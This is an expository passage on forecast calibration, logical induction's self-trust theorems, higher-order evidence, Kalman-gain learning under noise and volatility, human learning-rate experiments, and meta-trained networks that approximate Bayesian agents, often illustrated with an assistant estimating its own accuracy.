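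Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that calibration error over *T* forecasts cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts. They also show that a forecaster who may announce a narrow interval instead of a single number can reduce the error faster without randomizing.

Belot points out that randomising the forecasts does not help if the opponent sees each day's forecast before choosing the weather. For the same reason, it would not help the assistant whose lawyer reads the stated probability before deciding whether to review the draft.

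The result also shows that calibration is weak evidence of expertise. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who alternates correctly between 0% and 100%. Foster and Hart (2023) use this example to argue for judging expertise by the Brier score, which is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second.

Checking more subsets of days reveals more of this ignorance. Foster and Vohra describe weather in which two rainy days always alternate with two dry ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. A randomised method can pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. Even so, this guarantees only that past forecasts will eventually agree with past frequencies, and the next forecast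 may still be uninformative.

Foster and Vohra also present a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. It applies to any test that ends after a finite number of forecasts and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will almost always pass. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the events being forecast can pass it just as reliably, whatever the outcomes. A learner trained to pass a known calibration test could in principle do so without learning which of its predictions are unreliable.

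### Prices that nobody can exploit

Another way to test a forecaster is to bet against it. In the game that Vovk and Shafer analyse, a sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets at the odds the forecaster announces, without ever going into debt. The forecaster fails if the sceptic becomes infinitely rich. When the weather follows Putnam's rule, a sceptic who knows this can double their money every day. If the forecaster may randomise and knows the sceptic's strategy for the day, it can almost certainly keep the sceptic from becoming infinitely rich.

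*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses betting to define good reasoning about mathematical facts. The output of a known program is one such fact, because it follows from the code. Standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of any consequence of its beliefs as it is of the beliefs themselves. An ideal Bayesian is therefore certain what a program it knows will output, even if the calculation would take a century. A real reasoner has to guess such outputs, and if it is itself a program, they include the probabilities it will assign in the future.

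In logical induction, the reasoner gives each mathematical claim a daily price between $0 and $1, which serves as the claim's probability. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process slowly publishes proved theorems. Traders are programs that place orders at the current prices, and their running time must be polynomial in the day number. A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. These possible gains and losses come from valuing its shares in every way consistent with the theorems published so far.

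For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, each share brings a profit of 50 cents, so the trader's profits grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one exists by giving an algorithm that computes it. The algorithm merges the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader has no reason to trade.

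Such prices exist because the definition requires traders to respond continuously, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the order. If a trader buys a claim at a low price and sells it at a high one, it must do neither at some price in between. Oakes's weather doesn't respond continuously, because the chance of rain suddenly drops from 100% to just under 50% when the forecast passes 50%. If the chance of rain changed continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would be exactly right.

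### What a logical inductor learns about itself

The theorem on *introspection* concerns claims such as "the price of claim *n* on day *n* is between 60 and 70 cents". A logical inductor learns to price such claims near $1 when they are true and near $0 when they are false. It may be wrong when the actual price is within a small margin of 60 or 70 cents. As *n* grows, this margin shrinks to zero, and so does the error outside it.

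This small imprecision keeps the system out of paradox. Consider the claim "the price of this claim today is below 80 cents". If the price is 79 cents, the claim is true and a share is worth $1, but at 80 cents the claim is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that could respond to arbitrarily small differences would buy at any price below 80 cents and sell at any other, so no price would be stable. Continuous traders can't respond that sharply. Over a series of such claims, the price gets so close to 80 cents that they can't tell which side it is on, and to them it looks 80% likely to be just below. The imprecision has much the same effect as the coin toss in Foster and Vohra's method.

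The theorem on *unbiasedness from feedback* comes closest to a guarantee of accuracy. It applies to any series of claims that can be efficiently written down and eventually proved or refuted, and to any subset of them selected by an efficient rule that depends continuously on the prices. If a reasonably fast computation can establish how the earlier claims in the subset turned out before the next one is due, the average gap between price and truth in that subset approaches zero. Otherwise a trader could profit from the bias. For example, if the inductor kept pricing claims at 80 cents when only 60% were true, a trader could sell them for an average profit of 20 cents each. Dawid's theorem also concerns subsets, but it describes only what the forecaster believes about its accuracy, not the accuracy itself.

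Without timely feedback, the guarantee is weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in a cluster are all true if a particular, very remote digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't compute the digit should give each claim a probability of 50%. But after a cluster of a billion true claims, its record will look terrible, even though those claims all depended on one digit. In cases like this, the theorems guarantee only that the average gap between the reasoner's probabilities and the outcomes will return close to zero again and again.

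Other theorems concern *self-trust*. In the long run, a logical inductor's price for a claim matches the price it expects to give later, so it never expects its opinion to move in a particular direction. It also defers to its later self. Roughly,

P_now(claim | P_later(claim) > 0.7) ≥ 0.7.

If a logical inductor learned that more thought would raise its probability for a claim above 70%, it would give the claim at least 70% right away. This trust in its own later judgment is weaker than proof. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A logical inductor for arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction among proofs up to any length that a program can compute, but it never becomes certain that no contradiction exists.

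All these guarantees are asymptotic, so they describe only what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. The theorems don't give a date by which the inductor must have learned a given pattern, and they guarantee nothing about any single claim. A sequence of prices that is a logical inductor remains one after changes on a finite number of days, so its first million days could contain any errors. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A learner with a few hundred marked answers needs a result for finite samples, such as those for multicalibration.

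### Changing one's mind without Bayes' rule

Logical inductors don't update by Bayes' rule, since they can change their prices just by computing for longer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already defended this kind of updating under the name *radical probabilism*, the view that a person may reasonably change their probabilities without becoming certain of anything new. For example, someone who glimpses a cloth in poor light may come to think it is more likely green than blue, even if they can't say exactly what they saw. On this view, recalibration is a legitimate change of mind, although it is incoherent by Dawid's standard.

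But if any change is permitted, the view has no consequences for accuracy. One can derive calibration by adding the requirement that no bettor should be able to exploit the reasoner over time, but it is difficult to decide which bettors count. In the traditional argument for the laws of probability, a bettor counts only if a profit is certain. Suppose a forecaster assigns 80% probability to claims that come true 60% of the time. A bettor can bet against the next such claim, but may lose, and the pattern may stop. Because the profit isn't certain, the traditional argument doesn't rule out the forecaster's probabilities.

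Logical induction does count this bettor, because the bettor's possible gains are unlimited while its losses are limited. The calibration guarantee therefore comes from the rules of logical induction, not from giving up Bayes' rule, and it also holds only in the limit.

A radical probabilist also has to decide which of its future beliefs to trust, because drugs and faulty hardware can change beliefs just as careful thought can. It seems sensible to trust only beliefs that come from a sound process, but the laws of probability aren't enough to tell which processes are sound. Logical inductors have a similar limitation. Their self-trust applies to the prices that their algorithm defines mathematically, and if a fault corrupts the computer's memory, the prices it prints tomorrow may differ from those.

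### Evidence about one's own judgement

Suppose an assistant reads a long contract and becomes 90% confident that a clause is enforceable. It then learns that when it was 90% confident about contracts of this length in the past, it was right only 60% of the time. This is evidence about how reliably it reads such contracts, not about the clause itself. Philosophers call this *higher-order evidence* and disagree about how to respond to it.

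The assistant can treat its own conclusion like a reading from an instrument with a known error rate, and lower its confidence from 90% to 60%. If its record of mistakes is representative, staying at 90% would add (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09, to its average Brier score. The argument for staying at 90% is that the record doesn't change the contract's text, which supports that figure if the assistant read it correctly. But the assistant can't simply assume that it did. A figure above 60% would be reasonable if it had some evidence that this contract was easier than the others.

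The philosopher Kevin Dorst has proposed a principle called Trust for reasoners who aren't sure what their evidence supports. Write *R*(*q*) for the probability that the evidence really supports for a claim *q*. Trust requires that

P(*q* | *R*(*q*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

Under Trust, on the assumption that the evidence supports a probability of at least 70% for a claim, the reasoner should give the claim at least 70%. Requiring an exact match instead can fail when the right probabilities are themselves uncertain, because learning what they are may be new evidence. The self-trust theorem has the same form as Trust, with the reasoner's later probabilities in place of *R*.

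A reasoner should trust its later probabilities in this way only if it will still have the evidence it has now. In an example from the philosopher William Talbott, someone who has just eaten spaghetti knows that in a year they will have forgotten the meal. They will then estimate the probability that they ate spaghetti from how often they eat it, perhaps at 10%, but they shouldn't lower their confidence to 10% tonight. Dawid's theorem also assumes a perfect memory, which Kadane thought no real forecaster had. An assistant that discards old conversations should likewise be wary of deferring to its later self about what was in them.

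### Doubting the doubt

If a judgement needs checking, the check seems to need checking too. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that a reasoner who kept doubting in this way would end up with no confidence at all. For example, if each judgement is 90% likely to be sound and each level of doubt multiplies confidence by 90%, confidence falls to 35% after ten levels and about half a per cent after fifty.

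The multiplication assumes that a claim is certainly false whenever the judgement behind it is unsound. But unsound reasoning often reaches a true conclusion by luck. Suppose instead that a claim is 90% likely to be true if the judgement behind it is sound, and 50% likely if not. If the reasoner is 90% sure that its judgement is sound, its confidence in the claim becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

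Doubting the 90% in the same way replaces it with 86% and lowers the reasoner's confidence in the claim to 84.4%. The next level of doubt lowers it to 83.8%. Each level lowers confidence by only 0.4 times as much as the one before, so an endless series of doubts would bring it down to 83.3%. Other assumptions would give other limits, but an infinite regress of doubt does not have to destroy confidence.

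But the reasoner also had to come up with the 90% and the 50%, and no calculation can show that these are right. Yudkowsky answers the general form of this worry by pointing out that a mind can only use itself to examine its own trustworthiness. It should therefore use its current judgement as well as it can, including its judgement about where that judgement tends to fail. This is reasonable advice, since refusing to use a faulty mind doesn't supply a better one, but it offers little protection to a mind whose standards share the fault. Dawid's forecaster, for example, assigns probability 1 to being well calibrated. It can still change in response to the record of 80 days out of 100 if it is willing to be incoherent.

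## Setting the weight of new evidence when the world is noisy or changing

The beta-binomial learner and others that tally right and wrong answers give each new answer less weight than the one before, because they assume that their accuracy never changes. Suppose an assistant that started from Beta(8, 2) has answered 1,000 legal questions, 800 of them correctly, when a software update cuts its accuracy to 50%. After 100 more answers, its estimate of its accuracy is still 77%. The estimate would fall faster if new answers always had a substantial weight, but a chance run of wrong answers would also move it a long way. The best weight depends on how noisy the answers are and how fast accuracy changes.

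### The Kalman gain

When a quantity drifts at random and the learner has only noisy readings of it, the Kalman filter gives the best compromise between the old estimate and the new reading. Engineers use it for tracking, and psychologists use it to model learning. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) applies it to someone who tracks the changing value of a reward.

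Suppose a learner reads a cheap thermometer in a greenhouse once an hour. Between readings, the true temperature changes by a random amount with variance *Q*, the drift variance. Each reading equals the true temperature plus random noise with variance *R*. Before each reading, the learner makes a prediction, and the error of that prediction has variance *P*. After the reading, it updates its estimate with learning rate *K*:

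new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction).

The error in the new estimate is (1 − *K*) times the error in the prediction plus *K* times the noise in the reading. These two errors are independent, so the new variance is

(1 − *K*)²*P* + *K*²*R*.

This is smallest when

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*),

which is the Kalman gain. It is the best learning rate for that reading, and it is high when the prediction is uncertain compared with the reading.

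With this gain, the variance after the reading is (1 − *K*)*P*. Drift then adds *Q* before the next reading. After a while, each reading removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds, so *KP* = *Q*, and *P* and *K* stop changing.

| Drift variance *Q* | Noise variance *R* | Prediction variance *P* | Gain *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0.5 |

In the long run, the gain depends only on the ratio of drift to noise. Multiplying the noise by six halves the gain, and also multiplying the drift by six restores it.

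*P* is a forecast of the learner's squared error, so the filter contains a simple reliability model. But the filter calculates *P* from *Q* and *R*, without using its actual prediction errors. If someone sets *R* to 2 for a thermometer with a noise variance of 12, the filter will keep reporting a prediction variance of 2 when the actual variance is 5.3.

### Telling noise from change

A learner that doesn't know *Q* and *R* has to estimate them from its errors, and the size of the errors is not enough to tell them apart. Suppose the greenhouse learner keeps its gain at 0.5, which suits a drift of 1 and a noise of 2. Its errors have a variance of 4. If the variance rises to 17.3, the thermometer may have become noisier, or the temperature may have started to change faster.

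| | Variance of errors | Correlation between one error and the next | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift 1, noise 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drift 1, noise 12 | 17.3 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Drift 11, noise 2 | 17.3 | +0.38 | 0.86 |

More noise and more drift can enlarge the errors by the same amount, yet the learner should halve its gain if the noise has increased and raise it to 0.86 if the drift has. The order of the errors distinguishes the two cases. If the thermometer is noisy, a stray high reading pulls the learner's estimate up and the next reading tends to fall below it, so errors tend to alternate in sign. If the temperature is changing fast, the estimate lags behind, so successive errors tend to have the same sign. At the best gain, successive errors are uncorrelated. A learner can therefore raise its gain when successive errors tend to have the same sign and lower it when they tend to alternate.

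Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, also point out that volatility, the speed at which the quantity changes, and noise both increase the variance of the observations. However, volatility increases the correlation between consecutive observations, while noise reduces it.

Correlations take time to estimate. With *n* errors, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√*n*. For the estimate to be two standard errors from zero, the learner needs about 27 errors in the fast-drift case and about 108 in the noisy one. If conditions keep changing before the learner has seen that many errors, it may never work out which case it is in.

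### Models that learn the noise and the volatility

Many models of human learning estimate volatility but treat the noise level as known. The best known is Mathys and colleagues' hierarchical Gaussian filter. The review *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* explains its three levels using a bakery. The first level represents whether a pastry is good or bad, the second how often the bakery's pastries are good, and the third how fast that frequency changes. When the third level indicates fast change, each pastry changes the second level's estimate more.

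Piray and Daw's earlier paper proposes a simpler alternative, the volatile Kalman filter. After each observation, it estimates how far the hidden quantity has just moved and squares that distance. It then adjusts its volatility estimate *v* by a second learning rule:

new *v* = old *v* + *λ* × (squared movement − old *v*).

The constant *λ* sets how fast the volatility estimate changes, and *v* replaces *Q* in the Kalman filter. Piray and Daw found that this model matched people's choices better than competing models in two datasets.

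If the noise increases, a model of this kind can attribute the larger errors only to higher volatility, so it raises its learning rate when it should lower it. The later model by Piray and Daw therefore estimates both noise and volatility. It keeps many guesses, each with one value for the noise and one for the volatility, and runs a Kalman filter for each guess. It then gives more weight to the guesses under which the latest observation was more likely. In simulations, the model's learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise.

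Piray and Daw then disabled one half of the model at a time. Without the part that estimates noise, the learning rate rose when noise increased. Without the part that estimates volatility, the learning rate fell when volatility increased. A learner that can't estimate one source of error attributes those errors to the other source, so it adjusts its learning rate in the wrong direction. An overconfident agent makes a similar mistake when it blames disappointing results on outside factors.

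The full model also reconciles two old findings about animals, that surprises sped up learning in one experiment and slowed it down in others. In the first, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock, and some then had a few trials in which no shock followed the tone. When the shock later became stronger, those rats learned about the change faster. In the other experiments, animals received a reward after either every signal or only half of them. When the rewards stopped, the animals with the unreliable signal took longer to stop responding. In the model, sudden surprises after a steady period indicate volatility, while surprises spread evenly through training indicate noise.

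Neuroscientists often discuss these adjustments under the name *precision weighting*. Precision is the inverse of variance, and the Kalman gain is the reading's share of the total precision:

*K* = (1/*R*) / (1/*P* + 1/*R*).

On this account, the brain scales prediction errors similarly, so errors from precise signals change beliefs more. The hierarchical Gaussian filter applies such weights at every level. But the formula requires estimates of *R* and *P*, so a brain that used it would still have to distinguish noise from change.

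### How people adjust their learning rates

In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues tested 18 people who chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, the chance that blue was correct stayed the same. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, it kept switching. People's learning rates were higher in the volatile phase. A Bayesian learner that tracked volatility predicted 87% of their choices, compared with 85% for a model that gave each person one fixed learning rate. In brain scans, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, reflected the Bayesian learner's volatility estimate when people saw each outcome.

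Later researchers have criticised parts of the method. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (*Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, 2011) point out that the randomness of single outcomes changed along with the volatility, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of volatility. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (*A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, 2025) accept that people learn faster in volatile conditions, but doubt that a block's average learning rate reveals much about how people adjust.

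Other experiments have found the same effect and suggest that people can hold several learning rates at once. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, people played slot machines in two casinos, one stable and one volatile. They learned faster in the volatile casino even when the casino switched at random from trial to trial, and a second experiment with 51 people gave the same result. An assistant could similarly use a high learning rate when estimating its accuracy on tax law, which changes every year, and a low one for arithmetic.

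People adjust less well to noise. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) asked 70 people to choose between two shapes, each with a gain and a loss of up to £1. They varied noise and volatility independently between blocks of 60 trials. In volatile blocks, the average amount for a shape jumped between a low and a high range every 9 to 15 trials. The standard deviation of the noise was 5 pence in quiet blocks and 35 pence in noisy ones. The amounts covered about the same range in noisy, stable blocks as in quiet, volatile ones, so people could tell the two apart only by the order of the outcomes.

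People used higher learning rates when volatility was high, but noise had no consistent effect and even raised the learning rate in stable blocks. Some earlier studies found that people learn more slowly from noisy outcomes, but they either displayed the noise level on the screen or made the noise much smaller than the real changes.

Pulcu and Browning looked for the cause of the problem by comparing people with a Bayesian model that estimated both noise and volatility. The full model lowered its learning rate in noisy blocks, as it should. A version that couldn't detect changes in noise raised its learning rate sharply in those blocks, which people did not. The version that best matched people represented noise and volatility on coarse scales, in the extreme case as just "high" or "low". Its scale was coarser for noise than for volatility, and it often mistook noisy periods for volatile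 ones. When trials were sorted by this version's estimates, people's learning rates rose with estimated volatility and fell with estimated noise. People may therefore respond correctly to the noise they perceive but judge the noise level inaccurately.

This match is partly a result of the method, because Pulcu and Browning chose the coarseness that best fitted the same choices. They also measured pupil size, which they had not used to fit the model, and the results modestly support the coarse model. Pupils were larger when the coarse model estimated high volatility and low noise. Its noise estimate explained some variation in pupil size that the full model's estimates did not (*p* = 0.04), but its volatility estimate explained nothing extra.

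One theory holds that the brain signals volatility with the chemical messenger noradrenaline and noise with another, acetylcholine. Pupil size correlates with activity in the brain's main source of noradrenaline, but the pupil data showed a response to noise. Pulcu and Browning therefore think pupil size reflects belief updating in general, rather than only volatility.

It is unclear why noise is harder to perceive. In the greenhouse example, extra noise showed up less clearly in successive errors than extra drift did, and took four times as many readings to detect. This may partly explain the difficulty, although the amounts in the experiment jumped instead of drifting.

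### What people know about the task

Two larger studies found that people do adjust correctly to noise. The first was *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024), also by Piray and Daw. In the second, *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026), Fang and Piray gave the same task to 2,532 people online. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins from a hidden bird. The bird's movements provided the volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course provided the noise. On average, people raised their learning rates when the bird moved more and lowered them when the wind was stronger. The effect of noise was more reliable than the effect of volatility. In a second experiment, 723 people from the same group showed the same pattern in two tasks with yes-or-no outcomes.

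The instructions may explain much of the difference. Fang and Piray's participants knew from the story that there were two separate causes, and only had to estimate how strong each one was. Pulcu and Browning told people that the best option might change, but didn't tell them about the two kinds of uncertainty. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the difference came from the instructions.

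Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts tested the effect of instructions. Their participants chose among six options whose chances of paying out sometimes jumped. When participants knew the structure of the task, a Bayesian learner explained their choices better than simple trial-and-error learning. When participants were told about everything except the jumps, the Bayesian learner no longer explained their choices better, and in questionnaires afterwards they showed no awareness of the jumps. Telling people which causes exist is a form of explicit support, and people seem to need it in at least some tasks.

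Even with the bird story, people differed widely. Fang and Piray classified 349 people as treating noise as change, because their learning rates clearly rose with both. Another 315 treated change as noise, and 526 clearly adjusted in the right direction for both. The other 1,342 met none of these strict criteria. Many people therefore adjusted in the wrong direction, which the averages don't show.

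### Anxiety and the misreading of noise

Earlier studies found that anxious people adjust their learning rates less when volatility changes, and attributed this to difficulty estimating volatility. Piray and Daw proposed that anxious people underestimate noise instead. Such people would mistake chance events for signs of change and learn too fast even in stable conditions, so their learning rates would have little room to rise when volatility increases.

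The evidence is mixed. *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty* (Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan, 2026) found the predicted pattern in 50 people who chose among three options. People with higher anxiety learned too fast from rewards when the best option changed slowly but paid out unreliably, and they earned less in the noisiest of these conditions. Anxiety made no difference when the best option changed quickly.

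McCoy and Lawson (2025) reported less consistent results in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*. In their first experiment, with 80 people, noise made anxious people especially likely to switch options after a loss. In a preregistered replication with 160 people, anxiety instead affected how often people stayed with an option after a win, and this effect depended on both noise and volatility.

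Fang and Piray's much larger sample gives the theory only partial support. People who treated noise as change scored higher on anxiety and depression than people who treated change as noise (*p* = 0.02), but the three groups did not differ significantly overall. Across the whole sample, people with more anxiety and depression had higher learning rates in general, but their symptoms were not linked to how they responded to noise. Fang and Piray also note that some larger studies failed to reproduce the older finding about volatility. Anxious people may well learn too fast, but it is much less certain that misjudging noise is the reason.

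### When the feedback is false

All these models assume that noise averages to zero. If the greenhouse thermometer always reads five degrees too high, the learner's estimate will settle five degrees above the true temperature. From then on, its prediction errors average zero, successive errors are uncorrelated at the best gain, and *P* and *K* have the same values as with an accurate thermometer. The learner can therefore estimate the drift and the noise perfectly and never discover the bias.

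Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, study learners that can't observe whether each experience is reliable or misleading. A single misleading experience may look just like a rare but true one. The learner's beliefs also affect what it experiences next. If false rewards favour one action, the learner takes that action more often and learns less about what the alternatives would earn. Zhang and colleagues argue that a learner that relies only on immediate signals, such as reward or prediction error, can settle stably and confidently on a false belief. They give an intuitive argument for this but no formal proof.

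The proposed remedy is a second control loop called Monitor-Trust-Regulator, which runs alongside ordinary learning. The monitor records how the learner changes, for example how far its behaviour shifts after each update and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. The trust estimator uses these measurements to sort experiences into two clusters, and gives each experience a weight *w* equal to the probability that it belongs to the more stable cluster. The regulator multiplies the learning update by *w*, so each experience has its own learning rate, based on the learner's behaviour instead of a model of the noise. The trust estimates change slowly, so one odd result has little effect, and they can recover after falling.

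Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated running robot. In the main test, they replaced 30% of the rewards with random values. The average score was 854 with the method and 805 without it, and the worst scores were 634 and 383. Each average came from only five training runs, with standard deviations above 100, so the difference between the averages could easily be due to chance. Random replacement is also a weak test of resistance to false feedback. If it affects every behaviour equally often, it shrinks the differences in average reward between behaviours but doesn't change their ranking.

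A harder test corrupted rewards only in certain situations, which can make the wrong behaviour look best. The average score in this test was 1,914 with the method and 1,054 without it. In another test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training, so that good behaviour looked bad. Trust fell, then recovered after the true rewards returned, but Zhang and colleagues report no scores for this test.

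Zhang and colleagues also trained a small neural network to sort inputs into ten classes labelled 0 to 9. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The network's uncertainty fell quickly while it was learning these false labels. After the labels were corrected, its accuracy recovered to about 98% and its uncertainty stayed low. They conclude that the early false labels left lasting damage that accuracy doesn't reveal. Their evidence is that uncertainty distinguished the false phase from the later one with an AUROC of 0.81. But a network normally becomes more certain as it trains, and the false phase always came first, so the measure may only distinguish early training from late. Low uncertainty is also appropriate for a network that is right about 98% of the time. The regulator was switched off, so the experiment doesn't show whether the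 method can correct false beliefs.

The method depends on false feedback making learning less stable. Consistently false feedback may not do that, as with the thermometer that always reads five degrees too high. A second thermometer would reveal a constant five-degree gap, but the learner would still need some other reason to believe one over the other. Zhang and colleagues accept that signals from inside the learner may be uninformative when somebody adapts the deception to the learner.

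## Networks that acquire reliability estimates through meta-training

The learners in the previous section weigh new evidence using rules that researchers wrote. A neural network with a memory can instead learn such a rule through meta-training. In each task, the network predicts one observation after another, and its memory is cleared before the next task begins. Its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, change slowly over many thousands of tasks. The developers then freeze the weights and give the network a new task, so anything it learns there must come from changes in its memory. The network is trained only on how good each prediction was, but that is enough to make it cautious when it has little evidence.

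### How the loss teaches caution

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect with coins. Each training task is a coin whose chance of landing heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. The network is not given this number. Before each toss it forecasts a probability *p* of heads, and its log loss is −log *p* for heads and −log(1 − *p*) for tails. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

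Consider all the training sequences that begin with the same tosses. If a fraction *q* of them continue with heads, the average loss at that point is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The network can't tell these sequences apart, so the best it can do is forecast the frequency of heads across all of them.

A coin with chance *θ* of heads produces a particular sequence of *h* heads in *n* tosses with probability *θ*^*h*(1 − *θ*)^(*n* − *h*). Averaged over all values of *θ*, this comes to *h*!(*n* − *h*)!/(*n* + 1)!. Dividing the same expression for *h* + 1 heads in *n* + 1 tosses by this one gives

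*q* = (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

For example, of 600 such coins, about 300 land heads on the first toss, and about 200 of those land heads again. After one head, the best forecast for a second is therefore 2/3. A network that copied the observed share of heads would forecast 100%, and its loss would be infinite the first time tails followed.

A beta-binomial learner with the flat prior Beta(1, 1) uses the same formula, but nobody gave the network a prior or Bayes' rule. The mixture of training coins serves as the prior. A different mixture leads to different forecasts, as the last column shows for a mixture in which each training coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time.

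| Tosses so far | Share of heads | Best forecast, any chance of heads | Best forecast, 20% or 80% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 head | 100% | 67% | 68% |
| 2 heads | 100% | 75% | 76% |
| 10 heads | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 60% | 60% | 80% |

To make these forecasts, the network has to keep track of how much evidence it has. Under the flat mixture, the best forecast is 50% both after one head and one tail and after 50 of each. Another head should raise the first forecast to 60% but the second only to 50.5%, so the network's memory must distinguish the two cases even while their forecasts are the same.

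Marks on a learner's own answers could replace the coin tosses. If developers trained a network on many subjects, with accuracy that varied by subject, and showed it whether each answer was right, the same loss would train it to forecast its next mark as the beta-binomial learner does. Its forecasts would be calibrated on average over new subjects drawn from the same mixture, because its prior would match that mixture.

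### Comparing networks with exact Bayesian agents

Ortega and colleagues tested the coin argument on a small recurrent network, which updates a memory state after every observation. They trained the network, which had 20 memory cells, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. An exact Bayesian predictor needs only the number of heads and the number of tails, so its possible states form a grid. When they plotted the network's memory states in two dimensions, the result closely resembled that grid.

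*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared networks with Bayesian agents more systematically, on 14 kinds of task with exactly calculable Bayesian solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted random observations, such as coin tosses or readings scattered around an unknown mean. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines and was trained to maximize its winnings. Each task lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks on each kind. The networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayesian agents.

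To compare how the two agents work internally, Mikulik and colleagues fed them the same observations, trained a small translator network to convert one agent's memory state into the other's, and checked whether the translated state produced the same output. Translating from the meta-trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the other direction sometimes failed, probably because the meta-trained network stores more information than it needs. For example, the Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while the meta-trained network may be in a different state after each.

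A successful translation of states is weak evidence on its own. On the slot machines, even untrained networks often had states that translated well, because a large random network tends to retain some information about all its inputs. The similarity of the outputs is stronger evidence, and it appeared only with training.

The networks started from different random weights and converged during training on the Bayesian agent's behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues therefore describe Bayesian agents as fixed points of training. Once a network behaves like one, any change in its predictions would raise its expected loss, so further training does not push it to change. A network reaches this point only if it can represent the solution and training finds it. Networks with access to only the last few steps did much worse on some tasks.

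### Learning rates that respond to volatility

A network can also learn to adjust how fast it learns. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) simulated the experiment by Behrens and colleagues in which people learned faster when the better option kept switching. They trained a recurrent network with 48 memory units on 40,000 episodes, some stable and some volatile, in which it chose between two options. After each choice, the network received its last action and reward as input.

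With its weights frozen, the network behaved as if it had a higher learning rate in volatile periods, as people do. The activity of 37% of its units tracked the true volatility. Reducing the activity of the two units that tracked it most closely made the network learn more slowly, so the network was using this information. Training used a fixed learning rate of 0.00005, thousands of times lower than the rates at which the network adjusted its choices.

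But the training tasks made this adjustment easier. In stable periods, the better option paid out 75% of the time. In volatile periods, it paid out every time until the options switched. The learning rate should be higher both when noise is low and when volatility is high, so the network could do well without telling the two apart. Wang and colleagues report similar results from training tasks that didn't link low noise to high volatility, but give no figures. Researchers would have to vary noise and volatility independently to find out whether a network can distinguish them, a harder problem that many people get wrong.

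Wang and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying out stayed the same throughout each episode. The network tried both machines and gradually settled on the better one. It took longer to settle when the machines paid out 60% and 40% of the time than when they paid out 75% and 25%. The network was not told how hard each problem was, but kept exploring in the harder one because the evidence was less decisive.

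One proposal is that the brain works similarly, with the chemical messenger dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex until its activity can carry out fast learning on its own. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* later supported the idea that the slow and fast learning are separate processes, using an experiment on mice. Mice needed changes in the connections of one prefrontal region to get better at learning from one session to the next, but mice that were already expert didn't need such changes to learn within a session.

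### Inferring noise from context

Language models and most other recent systems use a different kind of network, the transformer, which can use everything in its input, or context. When a transformer adapts to a new task from the context alone, without any change to its weights, researchers call this in-context learning.

In principle, the log loss also teaches a network to estimate noise. Suppose it forecasts each reading with a bell curve whose standard deviation is *s*, while the readings really scatter around the mean with standard deviation *r*. If the mean is right, the expected loss, apart from a constant, is

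ln *s* + *r*²/(2*s*²),

which is lowest when *s* equals *r*. Forecasting a spread of 1 when the true spread is 5 costs 12.5, compared with 2.1 for the right forecast. If the training tasks include both quiet and noisy sources, a network can lower its loss by judging the noise from how far the readings so far have scattered.

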